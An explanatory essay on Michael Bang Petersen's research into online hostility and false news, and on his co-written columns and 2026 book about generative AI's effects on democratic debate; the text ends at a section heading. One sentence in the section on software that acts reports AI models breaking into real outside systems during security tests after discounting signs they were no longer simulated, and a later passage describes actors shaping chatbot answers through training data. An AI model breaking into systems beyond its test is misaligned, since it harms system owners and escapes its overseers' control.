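# Michael Bang Petersen on generative AI and democratic debate

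## Who Petersen is and where his view of online debate comes from

Michael Bang Petersen (born 1980) is a Danish political scientist and a professor at Aarhus University. His field is political psychology, the study of why people think, feel and act as they do in politics. He draws heavily on evolutionary psychology, which traces habits of mind to problems that human ancestors had to solve. His best-known research concerns behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, hostility in online political discussion and the spread of false news. Since 2023 he has led a large study of Danish democracy for the country's parliament. That year he and several colleagues also began writing about how ChatGPT and similar systems might affect trust and public debate.

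Those systems are generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. *Can you date more than one chatbot at a time?* (Adler-Nissen, Søgaard and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper article that Petersen co-wrote, describes such a model as a mathematical function that predicts the next word or sentence from what came before. IBM used language models for machine translation in the 1990s, and Google Translate and Siri relied on them for years before the American company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The scale was new, though, as developers went from training their models on thousands of documents in the late 1990s to around a billion by 2023.

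Misinformation, the other recurring term in Petersen's work, means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose. He has mostly studied people's motives for spreading it.

### Hostile people and false news

Petersen took his doctorate at Aarhus in 2007. From 2020 he led HOPE, a research project that tracked how citizens of democratic countries responded to the pandemic and reported its findings to the Danish government. He won the Danish science ministry's prize for research communication in 2022 for his work in those years on trust between citizens and authorities. He also directs a project at Aarhus on online political hostility, and two of his papers on this subject explain most of his thinking about digital debate.

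Alexander Bor and Petersen wrote the first, *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (2022). It starts from the common observation that political discussion feels nastier online than face to face. A popular explanation is that human psychology evolved for meetings in person, so people behave worse when they cannot see or hear the person they are arguing with. Bor and Petersen called this the mismatch hypothesis and split it into three claims they could test separately. The online setting might change how people behave. It might attract the wrong people into the discussion or drive the right ones out. Or it might make people see more hostility than there is.

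Bor and Petersen ran eight studies, combining surveys in more than one country with behavioural experiments, with 8,434 participants in all. The only support they found for the mismatch hypothesis was for limited effects on who takes part. People who were hostile in political discussions online were also hostile offline, and they tended to have a strong drive for status and to be drawn to politics. The studies also offered initial evidence that the internet nonetheless feels worse because these people's behaviour is more visible there.

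This was not the convenient answer for a researcher with Petersen's background, since a mismatch between ancient minds and modern surroundings is a standard evolutionary explanation. That makes the result somewhat more credible. The survey evidence is weakened, though, by its reliance on people's own accounts of their conduct. Someone who plays down his insults online may well play them down offline too, which would make the two look more alike than they are. The experiments partly address this problem.

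The second paper, *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter* (2021), has a title that summarizes its result. Mathias Osmundsen, Bor and Petersen wrote it with two colleagues, one of whom was Anja Bechmann, with whom Petersen later wrote a book on the same problems. The team compared three explanations for why people share false stories: they are ignorant or do not stop to think, they want to disrupt the social order, or they are looking for material to use against the party they dislike.

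To tell these apart, Osmundsen and his colleagues linked the psychological profiles of more than 2,300 American Twitter users to what those users had shared. They also measured the emotional tone of more than 500,000 news headlines. The ignorance explanation failed, the wish to disrupt received some support, and partisan hostility received much more. Users who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share false political news, and they picked stories that made those opponents look bad. The same motive lay behind their sharing of partisan stories from credible outlets.

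Both papers therefore trace the problem mainly to what people want from politics, whether that is status or a weapon against the other side, and less to ignorance or technology. A correction helps a reader who has made a mistake, but it has little effect on one who shared a story because it was damaging. And if hostile people behave the same way everywhere, a platform can do more to limit how far their posts spread than to change their character.

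It is less certain how well the second result applies elsewhere. It is a correlation from one platform in a country with two dominant and bitterly opposed parties. Denmark has many parties, and Petersen is careful about calling it polarised. In an interview with Jakobsen and Hansen (2026), in *Demokratiets fremtid*, he said that about a quarter of Danes would not want a neighbour whose politics belong to the opposite wing, but that no analysis shows polarisation rising along the classic left-right scale. He worries more about the division between people who support the political system and people who have turned against it. He attributes the second group's anger partly to a sense that they stand lower in the social hierarchy than they should, and he includes well-educated people whose education has not brought them the recognition they hoped for. The hostility paper also emphasises status.

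Petersen has not dropped the idea of mismatch altogether. In the newspaper column *Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023), he and four co-authors apply it to chatbots that act as friends or lovers. They argue that human biology has had no time to adapt to the internet, social media or AI, and they compare the chatbots to the oversized, colourful eggs that songbirds will sit on rather than their own. This does not contradict the work with Bor, since growing attached to a machine and being rude to a stranger are different kinds of behaviour. But the column supports the idea with an analogy and a handful of other people's studies, whereas Bor and Petersen tested it directly for hostility.

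### The power study

Petersen's other main source of ideas is his work leading Denmark's new "power study", Magtudredningen 2.0, which runs from 2023 to 2028. Scandinavian parliaments traditionally ask researchers every few decades to examine who holds power in the country and how its democracy is doing. The previous Danish study ended in 2003, before Facebook existed, and concluded that the country's democracy was strong. In 2022 the Danish parliament decided unanimously to update it, and the science minister, Christina Egelund, chose Petersen to lead the work, the news outlet DK Nyt reported.

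The mandate of Magtudredningen 2.0 limits what Petersen can say in its name. In *Projektplan for Magtudredningen 2.0*, Petersen, Binderkrantz and colleagues (2023) reason that almost any political solution involves trade-offs that science cannot settle. They therefore undertake to diagnose problems and leave the choice of policy to politicians, though they may outline possible directions and the advantages and drawbacks of each. They also promise to look for strengths and to examine myths about Danish democracy, both flattering and gloomy. Their reason is that, according to research on democratic decline, citizens sometimes support undemocratic measures because they believe that politicians or other groups are already breaking democratic norms. If that is right, exaggerated alarm about democracy can itself do damage. In the newspaper columns of 2023, by contrast, Petersen and his co-authors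 ask for particular policies.

In the plan, Petersen and his colleagues also list, as a working hypothesis, four changes in Danish society since the first power study: faster technological change, wider differences in living conditions, more professional politics and deeper globalisation. They suggest that citizens experience these changes as complexity and constant acceleration, with opinion and information fragmenting and individuals left more to themselves. To describe what new technology does to politics, they write of a "high-speed" society that puts pressure on a "slow-speed" democracy, wording they take from the political scientists Kees van Kersbergen and Barbara Vis. Democratic procedure is slow because it hears from many people, and its legitimacy depends on this. Under time pressure, a democracy may have to consult less or accept that it will solve problems less effectively.

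The contrast is useful, but the researchers support the claim that technology develops exponentially with a 2001 essay by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which is weak evidence for a statement about technology as a whole. The trade-off arises whenever a technology spreads faster than a parliament can legislate, even if its development is not exponential. Adler-Nissen and colleagues had made that point about language models six months before the plan appeared.

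A year after ChatGPT's release, AI had no theme of its own in the plan. It appears under the fourteenth of fifteen research themes, which covers the large technology companies' influence on Danish democracy and how far regulation, for instance by the EU, could check it. There the researchers name AI, along with algorithms, as a platform feature that may affect public conversation, for example by changing how news media earn money. They also want to know how foreign actors could use the platforms to shape what Danes read.

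More than 200 researchers have since contributed to the study through workshops and essays. Some of the essays deal with AI, but they express their authors' views and should not count as Petersen's. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Rebecca Adler-Nissen, one of Petersen's co-authors in the newspaper, also wrote with Liebetrau about AI as one of the technologies over which the United States and China compete.

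### Three tasks for a democracy

Binderkrantz, Pedersen and Petersen (2025), in *Det danske demokratis udfordringer* ("The challenges of Danish democracy"), set out the standard by which the power study judges the country. They compare their book to the survey that a buyer commissions before purchasing a house, and they ask whether Danish democracy can perform three tasks:

1. **Empowering citizens.** People need the means and the opportunity to take part, which covers the right to vote but also money, digital skills and a sense of belonging to the political community.
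2. **Forming a democratic will.** Citizens need access to information and a shared conversation in which different groups can influence both the agenda and one another's opinions.
3. **Making collective decisions.** The system has to reach common decisions that solve society's problems fairly and effectively.

This standard requires much more than free elections and civil liberties, on which Denmark does very well compared with other countries. The three authors acknowledge that a stricter standard will turn up more faults. They also chose to focus on faults, which they present as well-informed claims that need further study.

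Online debate falls mainly under the second task. In a policy brief on the book from June 2025, Magtudredningen 2.0 says the problems include commercial control over what people see on social platforms and the influence that stories popular there have on political debate elsewhere. Many citizens stay out of discussions on the platforms, and those who like harsh debate are the most active. That last point closely resembles Bor and Petersen's finding that a minority sets the tone and everyone else takes it for the tone of the public.

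Petersen explained to Jakobsen and Hansen why he judges democracy by its tasks. Mass parties once connected citizens to politics, and edited mass media once looked after the quality of public conversation. Anyone who equates democracy with those institutions will see only decline, so Petersen prefers to ask how the same tasks can be done under present conditions. He has found some grounds for optimism. Political talk inside closed Facebook groups, such as local ones, is often constructive. Research suggests to him that discussion on social media breaks down less because people sit in echo chambers than because they face opponents they would never meet offline. He also holds users partly responsible. He argued that nobody forced people onto social media, and that since they chose this entertainment over edited news, they can also change where things go from here. This hopeful view is in some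 tension with the 2025 book's concern about companies that control what people see.

### His statements on generative AI

Petersen has said little publicly about generative AI, and nearly all of it jointly with others. The subject did not come up in the January 2026 interview, in which he spoke only for himself. Three of the texts below come from a series of columns in the Danish newspaper *Politiken*. The June 2023 column refers to three earlier ones, two of which are included here.

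- **10 May 2023, *Politiken*, co-written (four authors).** Adler-Nissen and colleagues explain language models and warn of their effects on society, including on the credibility of online information.
- **23 May 2023, *Politiken*, co-written (five authors).** Søgaard and colleagues argue that technology companies will compete for users' intimacy as they now compete for attention, and that a trusted chatbot could sway what people buy and how they vote.
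- **15 June 2023, *Politiken*, co-written (five authors).** Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Create a public alternative to the tech giants*, call for regulation and for a publicly funded language model.
- **1 November 2023, plan for the power study, co-written (five authors).** AI in general, not generative AI in particular, appears in the theme on technology companies.
- **2026, book with Anja Bechmann, co-written.** The book deals with hateful posts and misinformation that challenge democracy, and is his longest treatment of these questions.

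## The 2023 warning about language models

The first of the *Politiken* columns appeared a little over five months after ChatGPT's release. Petersen wrote it with Rebecca Adler-Nissen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, and with Anders Søgaard and Sune Lehmann, two professors who work on AI. The column mentions models that "we" trained for machine translation in the late 1990s. This "we" can hardly include Petersen, so the technical account probably owes more to his co-authors.

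Adler-Nissen and colleagues start by presenting the technology as ordinary. Scientists have used algorithms to estimate mathematical functions since the late nineteenth century, and a language model does the same with text. They then ask the reader to imagine being able to continue any text as its author would have, whether poet, lawyer or scientist. This would evidently require knowing a good deal of law or organic chemistry, which helps explain why a text predictor can be useful for so much else.

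The other part of their explanation is scale. Large models have what researchers call emergent properties, abilities that appear only once a model is complex enough. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, could make plans, analyse documents, translate, and write Shakespearean sonnets about fart jokes. It had picked up these abilities from patterns in large amounts of text and from users' corrections, without any programmer asking for the sonnets or telling it how to translate.

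### Form and content

The four professors nevertheless write that a language model produces form, not content, meaning that it imitates genres well but has no real knowledge behind the text. They stress this because someone without the relevant training who uses a chatbot to draft a contract, act as a free psychologist or do the calculations for a motorway bridge cannot tell whether the result is sound, full of errors or harmful.

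The University Post, which covers the University of Copenhagen, reported that Adler-Nissen had received a chatbot-written application in her department, with references to articles that did not exist. She quickly discarded it, but a reader from outside the field might well have accepted the references.

But the warning is hard to reconcile with the thought experiment. If continuing a chemistry text well takes knowledge of chemistry, a model that does it well has presumably learned more than form. Søgaard took up this problem in a 2024 talk, *Hvorfra ved vi, hvad en sprogmodel ved?* ("How do we know what a language model knows?"). He described the objection that language models are parrots that mechanically combine scraps of text. Philosophers typically take knowledge to require a theory of the world and a justification for what one holds true, and they doubt that language models have either.

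In his slides, Søgaard asked whether anyone who says a language model understands must say the same of a water clock, or of the governor that regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engines. He answered no, because a governor may contain a model of something but has no model of the world. For language models, he pointed to research on whether their beliefs stay consistent when the wording changes, and on tracing their output to the training data. Søgaard, who co-wrote the column, was therefore treating whether language models understand as a research question, although the column had answered it in a phrase.

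By late 2026 the phrase was wrong as a general description of language models. That November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The statement, open since the late 1970s, implies that certain algebraic calculations can never be done efficiently. The models could not have copied a proof, because nobody had written one before, and imitating the style of mathematics would not have made their proofs correct.

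The practical advice has held up better. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument, so readers don't have to trust the model. No such program exists for a divorce settlement or a conversation about depression, so a layperson must still trust the text or ask an expert.

### Cheap text and its benefits

Adler-Nissen and colleagues expect language models to change society because everyone now has a skilled mediator of almost all the text that people have accumulated. Search engines already gave access to much of it, but users had to click through websites, then sort and translate what they found and make it usable. A language model does all of this without supervision, and can do so tens or hundreds of thousands of times a day.

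They grant that this could make the world better. People could get good information wherever they live, whatever their education, and despite disabilities that now hold them back. The models could also relieve labour shortages and take over work that people find boring.

The same abilities threaten jobs, including creative and highly skilled ones. Adler-Nissen and colleagues mention that some researchers think language models can be more skilled and empathetic than human doctors. They add that society has spent decades and a great deal of money training people for occupations now at risk. They expect both relief from labour shortages and structural unemployment, which persists because workers' skills no longer match the available jobs. Both can happen at once if different occupations are affected, but the column doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

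### Fraud and familiar voices

The first harm they describe in detail involves a telephone call. A mother answers an unknown number and hears her eldest child ask for 100 kroner to get the train home. She would send the money without hesitation, although software might have generated the voice. A language model can write the child's lines, but imitating the voice takes another kind of generative AI. People treat a familiar voice as good evidence of who is speaking, and easy imitation weakens that evidence even when the call is genuine.

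Their second example is romance fraud. A fraudster poses as a romantic pen pal for weeks or months, pleads financial distress and stops replying once the money arrives. Adler-Nissen and colleagues put American losses at half a billion dollars in 2022 and predicted a significantly higher figure for 2023. They reasoned that a language model would let one fraudster run tens or hundreds of thousands of conversations at once, up from a dozen or two.

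They named no source for the half billion, which makes the prediction hard to check. The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, keep separate counts of romance fraud, so a fair comparison has to use the same agency's figures for both years. Even then, the totals include only the fraud that victims report, and they do not show how many fraudsters used a language model. The reasoning is also incomplete, because a thousand times as many conversations need not bring in a thousand times as much money. Fraudsters still have to find people who are willing and able to pay, and get the payments past a bank.

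### Attachment and political influence

The title question, whether one can date more than one chatbot at a time, comes from online forums where people discuss their relationships with chatbots. Companies were already selling chatbot companions with a personality, a life history and a diary. Adler-Nissen and colleagues worry that such products will make an already absorbing virtual world harder to leave. They also raise two legal problems. A user's most intimate messages end up on a server in Silicon Valley, and the company might sell them as training data. It is also unclear who is responsible if a chatbot leads its user to lose money, vandalise a neighbour's car or commit suicide.

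Two weeks later Petersen, Søgaard and their co-authors, now joined by Ole Winther, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark and the University of Copenhagen, devoted a whole column to this subject. They describe Replika, a companion chatbot launched in 2017, which had two million users in 2018 and more than ten million by 2021. Some users speak of "post update blues", the feeling of having lost a loved one after the company changes the software. The column's explanation is that people readily see minds where there are none. They see faces in electrical sockets and take triangles moving at random for beings with intentions.

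The evidence that chatbots exploit this tendency is weaker. Søgaard and colleagues cite a study led by Jian Mou in which people enjoyed a conversation more, and were less inclined to switch to a human, when the chatbot seemed more human. A second study, from the China University of Geosciences, suggests that people with social anxiety enjoy chatbots most. The five professors acknowledge that chatbots might help anxious people, but also take the finding as a sign that some people are especially vulnerable. Neither study shows that people become dependent on chatbots, since someone can enjoy a conversation and still be able to give it up.

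The five authors then turn from attachment to influence. Most people would give more weight to a former colleague who says her headphones are the best in the world than to a bus-stop advertisement with the same claim. If a chatbot can win that sort of trust, its owner can use it to sell products or promote political messages. The authors concede that advertising on social media is often ineffective and that Facebook has persuaded only a limited number of left-wing voters to vote conservative, but they expect intimacy to change this.

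For politics, their main evidence is a study led by the psychologist David Rand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It found that using machine learning to match a political message to traits such as a person's age, gender and education can make the message 70 per cent more effective. This increase is relative, so if an ordinary message changes the minds of 10 voters in 1,000, a matched one changes the minds of 17. That could decide a close election, but it falls far short of controlling how people vote. Unlike the café example, which concerns trust in the messenger, the study concerns choosing the right message. A chatbot that knew its user well might combine the two, but the column offers no evidence on how much that would add.

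Later Danish research has found a simpler form of political influence. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested several widely used language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with a candidate test that the news outlet Altinget had made for Denmark's 2022 election. All the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, and their general bias was centrist or left of centre. Brandl concluded that this makes them problematic as a source of voting advice. Such bias can occur without intimacy between user and chatbot or a scheming owner, so the finding supports the broad worry about chatbots and elections more than the mechanism the column describes. It does not show how many voters follow the advice.

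### Less credible information

The first column gives the least space to the harm closest to Petersen's own research. Adler-Nissen and colleagues say that language models may worsen the spread of unreliable information and will dilute the credibility of online information, but they do not say how. People might believe more false things, or they might stop believing true ones because anything could be synthetic, as with the telephone call. These two problems call for different responses, but the column does not distinguish between them.

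In the second column, Søgaard and colleagues predict that people will increasingly get their knowledge of the world through chatbots. In 2023 people still chose their own sources, such as whom to follow on Twitter or which forums to read on Reddit. A chatbot that learns their preferences can choose for them, and it may in time message them unprompted about events they would want to know about. Because only the recipient sees a chatbot's private message, other readers can't object if it is misleading, as they can with a Facebook post.

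A third column, *The battle for control of artificial intelligence is crucial*, followed on 9 June, according to the University of Copenhagen. In the fourth, six days later, Søgaard and colleagues sum up the series so far. The harms they list include language models becoming a powerful tool for authoritarian regimes and criminal organisations, and shifts in power between and within countries. They add that GPT-4 can fabricate convincing misinformation, and compare the moment to the early years of social media, when a few companies gained control of the networks that connect people. They say this led to hateful discussion, rapidly spreading misinformation and a constant drain on attention.

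That comparison is broader than Petersen's earlier research supports, because in his studies with Bor and Osmundsen he traced hostility and the sharing of false news mainly to people's own motives.

### Software that acts, and the problem of speed

In 2023, language models were also beginning to operate other software. Adler-Nissen and colleagues note that the models could send emails, publish posts, build websites and make payments without human involvement. They ask what would happen if a model misunderstood a request and took control of software to fulfil it, or if hackers used such models to attack critical infrastructure. Events have since confirmed the general worry. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, having discounted signs that they were no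 longer in a simulation.

The four professors are most troubled that all these harms arrive at once. Police, courts, data protection authorities and the armed forces each face part of the problem, while parliament has to deal with all of it. The professors argue that democratic procedure is too slow for this because language models and the problems they create are growing exponentially.

The figures in the column do not establish that. The increase in training documents since the late 1990s amounts to a doubling roughly every year and a half, but two data points cannot show how the number grew between them, and the amount of training data does not measure harm.

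The past forecasts that Adler-Nissen and colleagues cite are inconclusive too. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat a chess grandmaster within ten years, and it took about thirty. In 2018 the World Economic Forum expected AI to program in Python in 2023, write school essays in 2024 and write top-40 pop songs in 2028. According to Adler-Nissen and colleagues, all three happened in 2022, though they don't name a top-40 song written by AI. They infer that people should now be careful not to underestimate AI. Their own forecasts for the rest of 2023 included progress in generating video from text and the first attempts to fill virtual worlds with interacting chatbots. These forecasts were loose enough that a single demonstration would have counted.

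The legislative timetable better supports their claim about speed. In May they wrote that the EU would "probably" pass its AI Act, which they hoped would contain many of these harms, by the end of the year. In June Søgaard and colleagues pointed out that businesses would then have 24 months to prepare, so the rules would not apply until late 2025 or early 2026 at the earliest. By then the public would have been using ChatGPT for about three years.

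## What the research says about falsehood, hostility and doubt

Three years after the columns, Petersen returned to the subject in a book with Bechmann, a professor of media studies at Aarhus. In *Når sociale platforme udfordrer demokratiet* ("When social platforms challenge democracy"), Petersen and Bechmann (2026) review Danish and international research on hateful posts and political misinformation for the power study. They call both kinds of post "problematic content", although much of it is legal. They describe the book as deliberately unbalanced, because other books in the series cover the good sides of social platforms.

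### How much misinformation Danes see

In its policy brief on the book, Magtudredningen 2.0 puts misinformation at about 1 per cent of all information in Danish networks on social platforms. The underlying study, by Filstrup and colleagues (2025), counted only links. In open Danish Facebook groups and pages from August 2023 to August 2024, 1 per cent of links led to sources that fact-checkers had previously found to have published false content. This measure can include links to true stories, and it misses false claims typed directly into posts.

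Holt and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure, 0.06 per cent, in Danish users' personal Facebook feeds from 2017 to 2022. The highest figure in the book is 7 per cent, the share of Americans' clicks on Facebook links that went to false news in 2017 and 2018. Petersen and Bechmann warn that all such measurements miss a good deal, because fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what circulates and researchers depend on the data that platforms release. They therefore do not conclude from the low percentages that the problem is negligible.

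Counting references to misinformation can also overstate the problem. Johansen and colleagues (2022) examined 9,345 Danish tweets about face masks during the pandemic and found that 5 per cent referred to misinformation. Half of those tweets rejected it, some by making fun of the people who believed it.

### Hostile posts and the people who go quiet

Danes see far more hostility than misinformation. In a survey of 26,000 people by Andresen and colleagues (2022), 88 per cent of Facebook users had seen strangers receive hateful comments, and 23 per cent said they had been targets themselves. Petersen and Bechmann suspect that many of the 23 per cent were not addressed directly but felt targeted by comments about their sex, ethnicity or home town. Politicians do receive hostile messages directly, and 67 per cent of the members of parliament surveyed by Pedersen and Severin-Nielsen (2024) reported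 intimidating ones.

The book defines a comment as hostile if it can frighten the recipient into leaving the discussion, or into agreeing without being convinced. Among the 26,000 Danes, 63 per cent said that hateful comments made them want to withdraw, whether they were targets or only witnesses. Just over 10 per cent of witnesses wanted to get more involved. Petersen and Bechmann conclude that hostile debate generally silences the majority rather than polarising it.

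People who wish to withdraw do not necessarily do so. Among witnesses, 72 per cent of women and 55 per cent of men said they wanted to withdraw, yet in another survey in the book, women avoided political discussion on the platforms no more than men did. The wish is also only weakly related to how much hate a person has seen. Petersen and Bechmann infer that a few hostile discussions are enough to put people off, but the same pattern would appear if many people disliked arguing about politics regardless of the hate.

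### Superspreaders and their amplifiers

A very small share of users, called superspreaders, produce most of the hateful or false posts. In a study of Danish Twitter users, Halling, Rasmussen and Petersen (2026) found that 1 per cent of users produced more than 80 per cent of the hate. But only 10 per cent of the users had posted anything, so superspreaders made up one in ten of those who posted. The Danish firm Analyse & Tal found that 0.2 per cent of users in open Facebook groups had posted 30 per cent of the hateful content.

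Danish data on who spreads misinformation are scarce. Petersen and Bechmann rely mainly on American research, including their own 2021 study with Osmundsen, in which 1 per cent of some 2,300 Twitter users, or about 23 people, shared 75 per cent of the links to false-news sites. This is partly because few people share news of any kind; 1 per cent of users also shared 30 per cent of the links to credible news sites. The book's claim that 12 people were behind 65 per cent of vaccine misinformation on Facebook and Twitter has weaker support. It comes from a 2021 report by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Facebook disputed it.

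Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) linked Danes' tweets to official records and found that hostile users were more likely to have a criminal record, but also had better school grades and came from richer and better-educated homes. In separate interviews with 25 Danes who had been hostile online, 22 expressed no regret. Petersen and Bechmann attribute this behaviour to political frustration and a thwarted desire for status, and they expect more of it in unequal societies. In a survey of 30 countries by Bor and colleagues (2026), Danes were the least likely to report being targets of hate, at 17 per cent, and Turks the most likely, at 46 per cent. Rates were higher where democracy was weaker and incomes less equal, which fits the theory, though countries differ in many other ways too.

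Other people then carry the posts to a wider public. In Aarhus Universitetsforlag's press release *Når sociale platforme udfordrer demokratiet* (2026), Petersen attributed this to politicians' conduct, ordinary users' attention and the priorities of the platforms' algorithms. A superspreader gains an audience by commenting under a politician's post. Analyse & Tal found attacks in about 1 per cent of comments in local and hobby groups, but in more than 6 per cent on politicians' pages. When the politician's own post attacked an opponent, the number of hateful comments rose by 660 per cent. Other users stop to look, as drivers slow down to see an accident, and only about a fifth are inclined to report what they see. Their attention leads the recommendation algorithm, which selects the posts each user sees, to show the post to more people.

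Magtudredningen 2.0 changes the meaning of a statistic from the book. According to the brief, politicians get four times as many interactions when they use hostile rhetoric themselves. In the book, the figure refers to posts that *attract* more hateful comments than average. A popular post draws more comments of every kind, so the figure does not show that hostile rhetoric brings politicians more interactions.

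Algorithms do not always favour hostile or false posts either. Researchers who tested YouTube with artificial accounts found that it recommended more of what a user already watched, including extremist videos. Meta, which owns Facebook, reduced political content in 2023 and brought it back in 2025. Petersen and Bechmann see such reversals as a sign of how much power the companies have, whichever way they use it.

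Binderkrantz and two colleagues had made a similar argument in 2025. They wrote that Danes had voluntarily handed much of the power over public conversation to companies that earn money by keeping users on their platforms. Several platforms had begun to favour entertainment over politics and to demote posts with links to other sites. Traffic from Facebook to news sites fell by 48 per cent worldwide in 2023. They mention AI, the metaverse and quantum computers as technologies that are arriving when authorities have barely put the EU's data protection rules into effect.

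The 2026 book extends the concern about control to AI models. Governments and interest groups can influence a chatbot's answers about a party, a treatment or a historical event by making favourable material available as training data or pushing to have unfavourable material removed. They can also use AI agents and fake accounts to simulate interest in a post until the recommendation algorithm promotes it. Petersen and Bechmann still give human activists a large role, because such campaigns do much better when they draw on existing conflicts and activists pass the material on.

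### Why a single falsehood changes few minds

It would be unethical to expose people to harmful falsehoods on a large scale, so there are few direct experiments. Petersen and Bechmann draw largely on research into political information in general. Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that advertising and campaign contact had zero effect on people's votes in general elections. Eady and colleagues (2023) also found no effect on Americans who had seen posts from Russian propaganda accounts in 2016. Petersen and Bechmann explain these findings by saying that people choose information that fits what they already think and resist the rest. On their account, distrust of institutions is more often a reason for seeking out misinformation than a result of seeing it.

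One of the studies they cite as evidence that effects are small suggests otherwise. Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed British and American adults false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points compared with a control group. The study measured stated intentions immediately after people saw the claims, and the vaccines did not yet exist. Still, the result suggests that people resist falsehoods best when they have already made up their minds about a subject, such as which party to support.

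Petersen and Bechmann accept that misinformation may have larger effects on people who see it continually. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), whom they cite on another point, provide some evidence that a steady stream of posts can influence political views. They randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. The experiment tested the whole selection of posts, true and false, so it does not isolate the effect of misinformation.

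A falsehood can also be dangerous without converting anyone. Claims of election fraud helped people who already believed them gather at the US Congress in January 2021. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026) that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. He said AI-supported conspiracy theories are part of the reason.

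### AI-made media and general doubt

Petersen and Bechmann worry more about people losing trust in information as a whole than about people believing particular falsehoods, and they expect AI to make this loss of trust worse. Generative AI produces authentic-looking content that may be false, and platforms with little human moderation spread it. At best, users must keep checking other sources, and at worst they stop trusting any of them. The policy brief calls this problem information scepticism, a general doubt about information that extends to what is correct.

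Such doubt helps liars, because a politician can dismiss a true story as fake. Schiff and colleagues (2025) tested this tactic on Americans and found that it won politicians some support when participants read about a scandal, but not when they saw it on video. Convincing AI-made video could make the tactic work against real video too.

There is good evidence that people struggle to recognise AI-made media:

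- **Images.** Danes did no better than chance in a study by Hove and colleagues (2024), whose authors include Bechmann and Adler-Nissen. The pictures showed famous people, crises and ordinary objects.
- **Video.** Participants in an experiment by Köbis and colleagues (2021) were right 57.6 per cent of the time, and they overrated their own ability.
- **Text.** Chein and colleagues (2024) found that people recognised 53 per cent of AI-written texts and 61 per cent of human ones.

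A larger and more recent test gave a slightly better result. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgments by 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62 per cent of the time. But the players had chosen to take part and, unlike someone scrolling through a feed, had been warned that some pictures were fake.

There is much less evidence that poor detection leads to general doubt. For this claim, Petersen and Bechmann rely on an experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), who showed British participants a fake video of Barack Obama. It left more people uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones had less trust in news on social media. The experiment used only one video, took place before the public had tools like ChatGPT, and its finding about trust concerned only news on social media. It is arguably reasonable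 for people to trust Facebook less if they trust the public broadcaster as much as before.

The detection experiments point to the opposite problem, that people believe too readily. Köbis's participants identified real videos correctly far more often than fake ones, largely because they tended to assume that any video was real. Chein's readers showed a similar tendency with text. If people mostly believe fakes, the immediate problem is credulity, and general scepticism is a prediction about how they will react after being fooled often enough. That prediction is reasonable, but Magtudredningen 2.0 goes beyond the evidence when it presents general uncertainty as something research has already shown.

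Danish fact-checkers at Tjekdet share this worry. Their announcement of a conference held on 1 December, *Minikonference* (2026), suggests that the greatest risk may be that people stop believing what is true. David Hopmann, one of the listed speakers, helps to lead the power study, so their view is not entirely independent.

### Can warnings create the doubt?

According to the policy brief, information scepticism can also come from public debate that presents misinformation as being everywhere. Nearly half of Danes worry that the news they see is false, even though the measured share of false news in Denmark is low.

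Hove and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving Danes either an alarmist or a balanced account of misinformation. The alarmist account made them more worried about misinformation and AI, but it also increased their support for democracy. This surprised Petersen and Bechmann, because studies elsewhere had found the opposite. In the United States, for instance, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) found that alarmist warnings lowered satisfaction with democracy. Petersen and Bechmann suggest that Danes' high trust in their institutions may explain the difference.

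The brief warns that alarm makes people reject correct information, but these results concern worry and attitudes to democracy and do not show that effect. If the warning is right, it also applies to parts of the book, which tells readers they can never be sure whether content on lightly moderated platforms is true.

### Persuasion in conversation

Researchers found small effects for posts, advertisements and other messages that a person sees briefly and cannot question. A chatbot can answer objections and keep supplying arguments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States in 2024, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of campaign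 advertisements tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 language models in experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation was about 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same kind of model. Adapting the arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. The models persuaded mainly by giving a lot of factual information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

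So persuasion by dialogue is an exception to the finding of small effects, at least in experiments. This result also weakens Petersen and Bechmann's explanation for that finding, since voters changed their minds after hearing information that went against their views. In the 2023 columns, Søgaard, Petersen and their co-authors expected chatbots to persuade through intimacy and knowledge of the user, but these chatbots did not know the voters and persuaded them with a lot of facts.

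Outside an experiment, though, a Trump supporter has little reason to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that campaigns for Harris. The selective habits that keep most people away from false posts would also keep them away from openly partisan chatbots. Those habits protect people much less against a slant in a general-purpose chatbot they already use for other things.

### AI in recent elections

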